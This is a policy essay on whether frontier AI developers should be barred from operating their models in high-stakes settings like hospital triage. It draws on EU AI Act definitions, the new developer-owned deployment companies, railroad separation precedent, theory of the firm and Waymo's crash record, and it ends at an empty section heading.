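# Should frontier AI developers be structurally separated from high-stakes deployers?

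## What would be separated, and how far developers already operate their own models

Structural separation is a legal bar on one firm owning or controlling two named lines of business. In artificial intelligence, the two lines would be training models and operating them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest capability available. Deployers are the organisations that operate a model in a particular setting. The question is whether the law should separate the two in high-stakes settings, where a failure could kill or seriously injure people, cause large financial losses or bring down an essential service. Most proposals to break up the AI industry would instead separate cloud computing from models, or AI firms from the big technology platforms.

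A hospital that wants AI to help sort emergency patients by urgency can buy access to a developer's model and have its own staff build and run a triage tool around it. Or it can pay the developer to build and run the tool as well as train the model. Whoever runs the tool decides which patients it assesses, monitors its error rate and switches it off when it goes wrong. A separation law would forbid the second arrangement but not the first.

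### The supply chain

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy report from Vanderbilt University, divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks) and applications. Its example is ChatGPT, an application built on GPT models that OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres.

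The hospital needs a fifth stage, operation. In a hospital or a power grid, staff have to connect the tool to live records, decide when a human must check its output, install updates and handle failures at any hour. A consumer chatbot involves little separate operating work, because the user opens the application and types.

Many firms already span several stages, which economists call vertical integration. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out cloud computing, offer models and control applications that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on such companies for chips and computing. Separating developers from high-stakes deployers would leave most of this integration in place. It would divide the model from its operation, but applications don't clearly belong to either side, since both developers and deployers can build them.

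Even a hospital that runs its own tool usually depends on the developer of the underlying model. Most leading developers keep their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, to themselves. Customers' software sends queries to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner, and the developer can change it, slow it down or withdraw it. Separate ownership alone would not end this dependence, because the hospital would still need an open-weight model, which it could download and run on its own machines.

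### Provider and deployer in European law

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role, so its terms are useful for describing the split. *Article 3* defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. It defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left both definitions unchanged. The Act also has a wider term, "operator", which covers providers, importers and distributors as well as deployers. In railways or electricity, the operator is the firm that runs the service, and that meaning is more useful here.

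One company can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for a firm's own use. A "downstream provider" is a firm that builds a system around a model, and the definition expressly includes firms that build on their own models.

Under the Act's definitions, if the hospital's staff build the triage tool on a purchased model, the hospital is both provider and deployer of the tool, and the developer is only the provider of the underlying model. If the developer builds the tool, sells it under its own name and runs it on the ward, the developer is the provider of both the model and the tool. The hospital may still be the deployer, though, because the test is whose authority the tool is used under, and doctors who rely on its ranking to decide whom to treat first are plausibly using it under the hospital's authority. A separation law that borrowed the Act's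 word "deployer" could therefore fail to cover a developer that runs its own tool in a hospital, even though it was meant to.

Roles can also change after a sale. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces in its consolidated form, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system. Under the 2026 amendment, it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

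"High-risk" is the Act's nearest equivalent to high-stakes. A system can qualify by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already regulates and that needs a third-party safety assessment, such as a medical device. It can also qualify by having a use listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage.

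The July amendment narrowed the product route. AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Until then, the rules do not apply to a developer that runs a triage tool in Europe.

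The EU AI Act's high-risk category only loosely matches high-stakes deployment. Annex III includes school admissions and hiring, where the harm is mostly to people's rights and prospects, and the Act excludes purely military systems. Its definition of a "serious incident" is a closer match. That definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but it also includes breaches of fundamental rights.

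European law already takes common ownership of a model and the system built on it into account, but only to decide who supervises the system. If the same provider, or providers within the same corporate undertaking, developed both, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system instead of national authorities. The exceptions are broad and include AI in regulated products, AI in critical infrastructure, and systems that financial institutions provide.

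### Degrees of separation

Separation comes in degrees, and a government could stop well short of forcing a developer to sell a division, such as one that runs triage tools in hospitals.

The mildest requirement is separate accounts. The developer stays one company under one management, and nobody's job changes. But it must keep separate books for the triage division, so that a regulator can compare what the division pays for the model with what an independent hospital pays.

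Functional separation goes further by requiring each business to have its own staff and systems and make its own decisions, though both keep the same owner. Engineers in the triage division could no longer see unreleased models before other customers, and the people who train models could use the triage division's patient records only on terms open to outsiders.

A ring-fence puts the triage business into its own legal entity within the corporate group and limits its dealings with the rest of the group, such as loans, guarantees or shared contracts. The aim is usually to keep trouble in one part from harming the other. If the developer ran out of money, the hospital's triage service would have its own assets and could keep running.

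Full structural separation means separate ownership, so the developer has to sell the triage business and stay out of the field. Only this removes the shared profit motive, because under every milder form the same shareholders still gain when the triage business buys the group's own model, whatever the rules on staff and accounts.

The ordering is a little rough. A ring-fenced company whose engineers are on loan from the parent may be less independent day to day than a division that has its own staff but isn't a separate legal entity. Even a ban on "owning or controlling" needs a threshold, because a developer with a fifth of the shares and a third of the engineers may have substantial influence without legal control. Both complications occur in the companies that developers set up in 2026.

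### What developers do now

Selling access to models is still an arm's-length business, and a very large one. OpenAI (2026) reported that more than one million businesses had adopted its products and APIs. Developers also sell finished applications built on their own models, such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Some of these products are now designed for sectors where mistakes are expensive, such as Anthropic's set of ten plugins for financial services and insurance firms. Developers also use their models inside their own companies, and this internal deployment raises separate problems.

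In 2026, developers began to send engineers, known as forward-deployed engineers, into their customers' organisations on a large scale. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes them as software engineers who alternate between the customer's teams and their own company's core product teams. The data-analytics company Palantir pioneered the role and, until 2016, employed more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers. By June 2026, Google was hiring them too (Liang, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts*).

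Such an engineer may advise a hospital or a bank, build a system for it, or run that system. Advising means helping the customer choose where to use AI, and the customer can ignore the advice. Building means designing the system, connecting it to the customer's data and controls, and testing it. The customer then takes over, but it inherits the engineer's choices about what the system checks and how it fails. Running means monitoring the system, updating it, and deciding when to take it offline. Only running makes the developer an operator in the full sense. A law aimed at operators would not cover advising, but it would have to specify whether it covers building, which accounts for most of the new activity.

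OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May 2026 with more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI owns a majority of the company and controls it. Its partners are nineteen investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (companies that combine software from several suppliers into one system), led by the private-equity firm TPG. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. An agreement to buy a second firm, Northslope, followed on 8 July, on undisclosed terms and subject to regulatory approval. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* put the combined team at "hundreds" of forward-deployed engineers.

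OpenAI says a typical engagement starts with a diagnosis of where AI could create the most value. The customer's leadership helps pick a few workflows, and OpenAI's engineers then work inside the organisation to "design, build, test, and deploy production systems". OpenAI puts less emphasis on running systems than on advising and building, though it credits the Tomoro team with experience of "building and operating" real-time systems for customers including the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic.

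The clearest high-stakes example is the Spanish bank BBVA. Zhao (赵), in *全力推动企业部署AI* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how an OpenAI engineer helped the bank build a credit-risk application that its own team had worked on for months. The engineer's design added a group of AI agents to review the output of other agents, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. These figures come from the bank, with no explanation of how accuracy was measured, and BBVA has an interest in the result as a founding partner of the Deployment Company. Still, the example shows how much influence a developer can have over a tool that its customer operates, since OpenAI's engineer chose the checking mechanism for the bank's credit tool. According to Zhao, teams of one to five such engineers stay with a customer for months to years. The Deployment Company was still choosing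 its first customers.

The Deployment Company is hard to place on the scale of separation. OpenAI calls it a "standalone business unit" and, in the next sentence, an extension of OpenAI. It has outside investors, which a division would not. But some of OpenAI's engineers are on temporary loan to it, and OpenAI advertises its close connection to the research teams as a "major advantage" because the engineers can build for upcoming capabilities. Functional separation would forbid roughly this arrangement. The company therefore has a distinct corporate form but very little of the independence from OpenAI that a ring-fence or functional separation would require.

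Anthropic's venture looks more independent on paper. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) announced it on 4 May, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs, also an investor in OpenAI's company, as partners. The partners named it Ode with Anthropic on 15 July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describes a standalone company built around the staff of Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May, and engineers from Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*, cites the Wall Street Journal in describing a $1.5 billion joint venture with around $300 million from each of the three lead partners and an engineering team of roughly 160.

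If ownership were proportional to cash invested, Anthropic would hold about a fifth of its company. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Hellman & Friedman's specifies the actual split or who appoints the board. A ban on majority ownership might therefore cover OpenAI's company but not Anthropic's, even though both exist to deploy the developer's models and place the developer's engineers inside the customer's organisation.

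Ode also seems to come somewhat closer to running systems. According to the joint press release on the site of GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and one of the investors, the new firm will help "design, build, and maintain" deployments, and Anthropic promises support "over the long term". Anthropic's stated reason for the venture is that community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems lack the in-house resources to "build and run" such systems. Its example is a group of medical practices where clinicians lose hours to documentation, coding and insurance approvals, which are administrative tasks rather than clinical decisions such as triage. The customers Parekh names are a maker of garage-door openers and two accounting firms, none of them in health care.

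Developers do not have to do this work themselves. Anthropic leaves its largest customers mainly to systems integrators and consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reports that IBM agreed in August 2026 to use OpenAI's models and OpenAI-trained forward-deployed engineers in its consulting services. A large bank can thus already hire a firm that no developer owns to build it a frontier system. The small banks and regional hospitals that Anthropic had in mind probably have the fewest alternatives.

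## The case for separating ownership

The most developed case for separation comes from competition law and predates commercial frontier models. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, examined companies that run a marketplace and also sell in it. Amazon, for example, hosts independent merchants, can see which of their products sell best, and can then make its own versions. Apple decides which apps iPhone owners can install, and in 2016 Spotify complained that Apple had blocked a new version of its app to protect Apple Music. Merchants and app makers in this position depend on a rival to reach their customers.

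A developer that ran its own triage tools would hold similar power over other firms that build them on its model. It could let its own division use a new model months before anyone else, or study how rivals' software queries the model and copy what works. Khan wrote before any company sold access to a frontier model, so this argument extends the theory to a new industry, but the conflict of interest is much the same.

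### Khan's reasons for separation

Khan reviewed past separations in railways, banking, television and telephones and found six recurring reasons. Lawmakers and regulators wanted to end conflicts of interest, to stop firms using protected profits to enter new markets, to keep essential systems stable, to promote diversity, to limit concentrated power, and to have a rule that officials could enforce.

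Where the concern was conflicts of interest, the policymakers Khan describes treated a firm's incentive and ability to favour its own business as enough of a threat, even without proof of abuse. On that view, supporters of separation don't have to show that OpenAI or Anthropic has mistreated a rival or a hospital. This is a low standard of proof, and whether it is too low depends on how serious the downsides of separation would be.

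The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, faced this trade-off in the early 1970s, when telephone companies wanted to use their spare computing capacity to sell data processing. The FCC accepted that this might lower costs, but it decided that the potential for abuse outweighed the benefit, and it wanted the companies to keep spare capacity for breakdowns. It required telephone companies to run data processing through separate affiliates that did not share the parent's name. The OpenAI Deployment Company and Ode with Anthropic both have a developer's name in their own, which that rule would have prohibited.

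However, the FCC's rule required only functional separation, since the telephone companies still owned the affiliates. Khan found no clear pattern in whether governments chose a complete ban or required only separate affiliates. The theory therefore supports some kind of separation, but the case for separating ownership also has to show why separate staff and systems would not be enough.

Some of the six reasons also fit AI better than others. The worry about protected profits arose because telephone companies were regulated monopolies with a nearly guaranteed return, which they could use to undercut independent data processors. Frontier developers have rivals and no such guarantee. The worry about stability fits better. When US banks moved into trading physical commodities, critics asked what would happen if Morgan Stanley caused an oil spill like BP's, which cost $61.2 billion, and whether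 taxpayers would have to pay. A developer that ran hospital triage could face injury claims large enough to threaten the company and every other business that depends on its model.

Khan's argument also depends on a bottleneck, a route to customers that other firms can't avoid. Governments ended most of the separations in the article once they judged that new routes had weakened the bottleneck, with banking as the exception. A hospital can choose among several frontier developers or run an open-weight model itself, so it has more options than a coal mine served by a single railway. That weakens the competition-based case for separating AI developers, at least while several of them sell comparable models.

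### The Hepburn Act

The coal railroads are the classic precedent. By 1900 a handful of American railroads controlled the market for anthracite, a hard coal, and six firms owned 90% of the country's supply. The railroads would not give independent mines enough wagons to get their coal to market. Congress had already outlawed this kind of discrimination through a conduct rule, the Interstate Commerce Act, but the railroads had got round it by owning both the tracks and the coal.

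In the Hepburn Act of 1906, the U.S. Congress targeted railroads' ownership of the goods they carried. From May 1908, its "commodities clause" barred railroads from carrying across state lines anything they had mined or made, or in which they had "any interest direct or indirect". The clause exempted goods for a railroad's own use, such as coal for its locomotives. It also exempted timber, because several senators argued that railroads built only to haul lumber would otherwise go bankrupt. An earlier draft also covered oil and gas pipelines, but the industry successfully lobbied for their removal. The Senate passed the Act by 71 votes to 3.

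The railroads had a real grievance, because Pennsylvania and other coal states had encouraged them to buy mines, in some cases by writing the right into their corporate charters, and the new law penalised them for doing so. When the Attorney General sued six companies that had kept their coal holdings, one of them challenged the Act as unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1909 but read it narrowly. A railroad could carry coal it had mined, provided it sold the coal before the journey began. It could also carry the coal of a genuinely separate company in which it held shares. Justice John Harlan dissented, warning that railroads would use "one device or another" to defeat the purpose of the Act.

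Railroads did try to get around the Act. In 1911 the Court ruled against a railroad that used its shares to run a coal company as if it were a department. In 1915 it held that a railroad and the coal company it had spun off were not trading at arm's length. The two shared directors and an office building, the railroad's vice president was the coal company's president, and their contract effectively barred the coal company from dealing with anyone else. In 1920 the Court used antitrust law to close a gap in the Act, ordering "entire independence" between a railroad and a coal company owned by the same holding company. By then the test was control, regardless of who formally held the shares.

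If that test were applied to AI, it would probably cover the OpenAI Deployment Company. Anthropic's venture would be harder to judge because little is public about who controls it.

Some critics doubted that the Act had worked, because railroads continued to dominate the coal business. Khan notes that others blamed J.P. Morgan and other large banks, which had arranged to control several interests at once. Congress needed a second law and about fourteen years to turn a one-sentence ban into a separation that the courts would enforce.

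### Proposals for the AI industry

Law professors Tejas Narechania of Berkeley and Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt brought this tradition to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that separation stops a firm from using power in one business to gain an advantage in another, disperses economic power, and leaves room for a more varied set of companies downstream. Perhaps its most important advantage, in their view, is that it is easier to administer than a conduct rule, because the regulator only has to prove that a company is in the forbidden line of business.

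The coal cases suggest that this is too optimistic. Narechania and Sitaraman say the Hepburn Act barred railroads from carrying goods from any company in which they had a stake, but that is close to Harlan's reading, which the majority rejected. Judges spent years deciding what counted as a forbidden interest. Separation is still easier to enforce than equal treatment, because directors, shareholdings and exclusive contracts change slowly and leave records, whereas a regulator enforcing equal treatment has to keep examining prices and access decisions. Khan quotes Makan Delrahim, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that conduct remedies turn the government into "a roving ombudsman into the affairs of business". Narechania and Sitaraman add that firms may be afraid to report a supplier they can't do without. A company whose triage product runs on one developer's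 model might well keep quiet about unequal treatment.

Their main proposal for AI would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, rather than developers from deployers. Cloud companies would sell computing power much as utilities sell electricity, and would have no models or applications of their own to favour. For foundation models, they suggest neutrality rules that would let a developer keep running triage tools as long as it served competing toolmakers on equal terms. They treat separation and equal access as complements because a separated supplier can still turn customers away or charge prohibitive prices.

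The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* comes closer to addressing who should operate models. The institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, lists several forms that separation might take. It could bar cloud companies from the foundation model market, chip designers from investing in AI developers, or foundation model companies from "other markets related to AI".

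Read literally, that last option would bar OpenAI from running a hospital's triage tool. It would probably also bar ChatGPT, so it goes well beyond high-stakes uses. The hospital example depends on whether a triage service counts as a market related to AI or as part of health care, and AI Now does not define the term. AI Now mentions the option in one clause of a list of possibilities. Its stated purpose is to curb dominance in the supply chain and does not include safety in hospitals or power grids.

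Courts seem unlikely to order such a split on their own. Two federal judges found that Google had illegally monopolised online search and advertising technology, but neither broke up the company (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). A legislature would probably have to require separation.

In 2021 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. A House committee approved it, but it did not become law. On 1 October 2026 she released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, under which every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. According to her *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*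 (2026), the charter's continuous federal oversight, safety mandates and structural separation are modeled on national bank charters, and its testing before release is modeled on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the framework, which is not yet a bill. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, a new federal authority would charter smaller ones, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Chartered companies would have to stay out of search and social media, and could not own businesses in sectors including retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would also prohibit interlocking boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals,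 which closely resemble the arrangements that coal railroads used.

Jayapal has explained the split between infrastructure and systems more concretely than the rest of the framework. At an event on 1 December, she said that Amazon Web Services would have to keep either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems and divest the other. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, compared the idea to the law that separated commercial from investment banking after the 1929 crash. But if Amazon sold its cloud business and kept its models, this part of the framework would not stop it from running those models in hospitals.

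The ban on owning banks and drug companies comes closer to separating developers from high-stakes deployers, because it would keep AI companies out of some industries where mistakes can do serious harm. But an AI company can help deploy AI in a bank without owning it. An OpenAI engineer helped build BBVA's credit-risk tool, and a ban on ownership would not obviously prevent that. The framework also leaves "AI company" undefined, so a bank that trained its own fraud-detection model might conceivably count as one and be barred from owning its banking business.

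In an op-ed for The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that market structures, surveillance business models and profit motives drive the risks of AI. She begins with a 19-year-old who died after asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs. Her direct remedies for dangerous systems are federal testing before release and emergency shutdowns ordered by federal inspectors. She doesn't propose that an independent company operate the model.

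No one appears to have published a proposal to bar frontier developers from operating models in high-stakes settings while still allowing them to sell access.

### The second-check argument

The case for separating ownership needs an argument about safety as well as market power to address concerns such as a triage tool missing heart attacks. No named author appears to have made this argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction.

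1. An independent operator can refuse a model, delay an update or switch to another supplier.
2. A developer that operates its own model judges its own product, and it loses money if the verdict is bad.
3. Separate ownership therefore adds a second check, because the model reaches patients only if the developer releases it and an independent operator accepts it.

The claim that a company may not judge its own product impartially has named defenders only by analogy with banking. Khan describes a long-standing fear that a bank with a commercial business will lend to suit that business instead of assessing borrowers on their merits. When Walmart tried to acquire a bank in the 2000s, critics predicted that it would press the bank to overlook credit problems. A hospital's operator makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a model is ready for patients, and a developer's own triage division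 would face similar pressure to approve the model. The analogy is reasonable, although the people Khan cites were worried about credit and competition, not AI safety.

The reconstructed argument for separation includes the claim that an independent operator can refuse, delay or switch, which is only sometimes true. Suppose a developer updates its model and the operator notices that the tool now ranks elderly patients with chest pain too low. The operator can stay on the old version while the developer fixes the fault, but only if the developer still offers that version through its API. Switching is harder because the operator needs a second model that it has already connected and tested, as well as staff who can tell that the first one has got worse. A large hospital group might manage this, but a regional hospital probably couldn't, and the contractor it hired might not either. For operators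 to be able to delay updates, a separation law would need companion rules, such as a duty to keep old versions running for a fixed period.

An independent operator also has money at stake, since it earns fees only while the tool runs. But unlike a developer's own division, it has no reason to prefer one developer's model to another's. It loses this advantage if it has built its whole service on one model and can't afford to switch, because any doubt about that model then threatens its own business.

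The conclusion that separation adds a check is also a reconstruction, and it depends on how the operator tests. In an invented example, a developer's tests miss one dangerous fault in ten, and the operator's tests miss half of the faults that reach them. If the two sets of tests are independent, one fault in twenty gets through to patients. If the operator only reads the developer's test results, it catches nothing the developer missed, and one in ten gets through. A developer that expects someone else to test again may also take less care. If it began to miss two faults in ten, even a fully independent operator would only bring the rate back down to one in ten.

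A hospital inspector or an outside testing body could provide a second check without a change of ownership, but an inspector visits only occasionally, while the operator sees the tool on every shift and can switch it off at any hour. Under functional separation, the developer would give that job to a separate team of its own, but the team would be overruling a product that the developer's shareholders profit from. Harlan's warning about devices applies to reporting lines of this kind as well as to coal contracts.

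## The case for letting developers operate in critical settings

The main argument for integration is that when a model fails, its developer knows the most about it. The developer has the training records and its own test results, and if it supplies many customers, it may see the same fault in several places. It can also repair the model, which customers of a closed model cannot do. If these advantages are large, a law that kept developers out of hospitals could make patients less safe, even if it removed every conflict of interest that worried Khan.

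### One fault, from discovery to repair

In the earlier example, an update makes the triage tool rank elderly patients with chest pain too low. If this affected one emergency patient in 2,000, a hospital that sees 100 a day would get a case about every three weeks, and its doctors might well treat each as a one-off. The hospital would need around 200 days to collect ten cases. A developer that ran the tool in fifty similar hospitals could collect ten in four days, provided that staff recorded their corrections.

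Next, someone has to find the cause. The fault could be in the model, in the instructions the tool gives it, or in the link to patient records, which might have stopped passing on patients' ages. The developer can run the ten cases through the old and new versions of the model and then look for what changed in training. An independent operator with access to both versions can run the same cases, but it can't investigate the training.

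If an AI tool used in fifty hospitals makes errors with patients over 65 who have chest pain, those patients need protection before the fault is fixed. Whoever runs the tool can send them all straight to a nurse, return to the old version, or switch the tool off. A developer that runs the tool can do this in all fifty hospitals on the same afternoon. If the hospitals run it themselves, the developer can restore the old version through its API, but only the hospitals can change what happens on the ward.

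The developer corrects the model, adds the ten cases to its tests and checks that the correction hasn't pushed other patients too far down the list. It then releases the new version to a few hospitals before the rest, and withdraws it if the fault returns.

Separate firms can take the same steps, but they have to hand the problem back and forth. The operator must get permission to send patient records to another company, persuade the developer that the fault isn't in the operator's own software, and test the repair before installing it. The test may catch a mistake, but the other hand-offs mostly add delay. In a single company, one manager can order every step, and an injured patient has fewer firms to pursue.

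Some of this advantage comes from scale rather than ownership. An independent contractor that ran the tool in fifty hospitals would find ten cases just as quickly, and a developer could pool reports from fifty separate operators. Owning the triage business also doesn't guarantee access to the right data. A missed heart attack may show up hours later in the hospital's records, which the developer can read only if the hospital lets it. Central control may also have let the faulty update reach all fifty hospitals at once.

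Developers may also know much less about their customers than about their models. Zhao quotes Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who said that AI labs lack direct access to boards and top executives and can't discuss business transformation in depth. OpenAI responded that it often talks to boards about AI strategy. In a hospital, the equivalent would be not knowing how a ward works at night. Forward-deployed engineers are partly a way to fill such gaps, since working inside a customer's organisation should teach them a good deal about how it runs.

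### What a contract can't settle in advance

Two separate firms could shorten the hand-offs with a better contract. For example, it could require the operator to report a suspected fault within 24 hours and the developer to keep the previous version available. The economic case for common ownership rests on the problems that would remain even under the best contract the firms could write.

Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist if markets can coordinate production. He answered that using a market is costly. Buyers and sellers have to find each other, negotiate, and bargain again when circumstances change, whereas an employer can give instructions. Oliver Williamson, in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), focused on trading partners who can no longer easily replace each other, because each can then exploit any gap in the contract.

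A triage contract would have plenty of gaps. Suppose the repaired model ranks chest pain correctly but takes two minutes longer per patient, and the waiting room is filling up. Has the developer met its duty to correct faults? Can the operator keep the old version and have a nurse check the results, and who pays for the nurse? A clause could have covered this case, but nobody can foresee every such trade-off. Separate firms may have to negotiate while patients wait. If one company owns and operates the model, its managers can decide at once which version to run.

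Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart formalized this idea in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They treated ownership as the right to make any decision about an asset that the contract leaves open. This right matters long before any dispute, because it affects how much each side is willing to invest.

In a simplified example, a developer could spend $6 million on a monitoring system that would prevent $10 million of losses at one operator's triage service and be useless anywhere else. If the two firms can't describe the system precisely enough for an enforceable contract, they have to bargain over the $10 million after the developer has spent its money. With an equal split, the developer would get $5 million and lose $1 million overall, so it wouldn't build the system. If it owned the triage service, it would keep the full $10 million and gain $4 million, so it would build the system.

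The same logic can favour separation. The most valuable investment might be the operator's, such as months spent learning how each ward works. An independent operator has a reason to acquire that knowledge because it can take much of it to another model supplier if the developer treats it badly. The head of a developer-owned division has less reason, because the developer controls the contracts and software that make the knowledge profitable. In Grossman and Hart's theory, integration can leave the two firms worse off. Ownership should go to the side whose uncontracted investment matters more, and it isn't obvious which side that is in triage.

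This is a reason to let firms choose their own structure, though they will choose what is profitable, which may not be safest for patients. Common ownership also leaves one incomplete contract in place, because a developer that runs the triage tool still has to agree terms with the hospital, and the two can still dispute who pays for the extra nurse.

### Barnett's case against early intervention

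Jonathan Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that such choices should be left to the market. He thinks AI partnerships most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which large technology companies supply money and computing power and developers supply innovation. He says regulators who want to act before any harm appears are like the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

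Part of his argument is an old reply to the fear that a monopolist can extend its power from one stage of a supply chain to the next. A developer with the only usable model could already set its API price at the most hospitals would pay. Raising the price of triage as well would drive customers away. So a firm that integrates probably does so for another reason, such as to lower costs or remove a double markup.

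Barnett accepts that there are exceptions, because an integrated firm can shut out equally efficient rivals by forcing them to enter both markets at once. He considers this a coherent account of the US government's case against Microsoft, which had bundled its own browser with Windows and made it harder for Netscape to distribute a competing one. But he wants evidence of such harm before the authorities act, and says it is not enough that a product disadvantages competitors.

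Barnett also asks critics of the Microsoft partnership to explain how OpenAI could realistically have entered the market as quickly without it. OpenAI needed billions of dollars and huge data centres, and he thinks the company might have remained a little-known startup without Microsoft. Supporters of separation similarly need to show that a competent independent operator would be available to run the triage tool, even for a small regional hospital.

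Barnett, however, studies the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI in detail and counts the AI companies in which thirteen large technology firms invested between July 2019 and December 2025. His total of 648 includes some companies more than once. Anthropic, for example, appears under Alphabet, Amazon and Salesforce. Most of the investments were in applications and tools. He does not examine how developers run models in hospitals, banks or power grids, and his data end before OpenAI and Anthropic launched their deployment companies. He calls his analysis "inherently tentative" because the market is so young.

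His reasons for thinking the partnerships harmless don't apply well here either. By his account, Microsoft had a minority stake in OpenAI without voting rights, and by October 2025 OpenAI was free to buy its computing elsewhere. OpenAI, by contrast, controls the OpenAI Deployment Company. Barnett is mainly defending contracts and minority investments between separate, specialised companies, and he warns that obstructing them would push firms to do more in-house, which he considers inefficient. His article is therefore a better argument against the government choosing the industry's structure than for developers running hospital tools.

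### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, develops and operates a driving system in a setting where mistakes can kill people. It isn't a frontier developer, since it builds software for one task instead of general-purpose models. But it has the kind of control needed in the triage example. It monitors its cars, uses their sensors to record crashes, and tests each new software version against its own safety criteria before release.

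Waymo has published a comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas of Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It covers 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to June 2026. The comparison uses the crashes that Waymo has to report to the federal road-safety regulator and police records of crashes involving human drivers. It excludes freeways and adjusts the human crash rate to give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

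| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo had about 3 of the most serious crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The differences are far too large to be chance. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. It also varied by type of crash, and was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

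Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and uses peer-reviewed methods. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had earlier applied those methods to 56.7 million miles. Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, and it gives no separate result for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles. Its benchmark is the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted, so the advantage over a sober and attentive driver would be smaller. But people fail to report many crashes to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for any reported injury, so the other two reductions may be too low.

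An outside study gives broadly similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small. The researchers had to judge which minor collisions a person would have reported. They also relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo features the institute as a research partner.

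Waymo's record is strong evidence that one company can develop and run a safety-critical AI system with very good results. It doesn't show that common ownership produced those results, because both analyses compare Waymo with human drivers. Testing that would require comparing Waymo with a driving system that one company developed and another operated. US crash data don't currently allow this, because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS therefore could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, including Cruise, which also ran its own driverless cars.

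Waymo's success might come from its sensors, its spending or its choice of cities. A separate taxi company might do just as well with the same cars if its contract gave Waymo all the sensor data and control over software updates.

### BBVA's credit-risk tool

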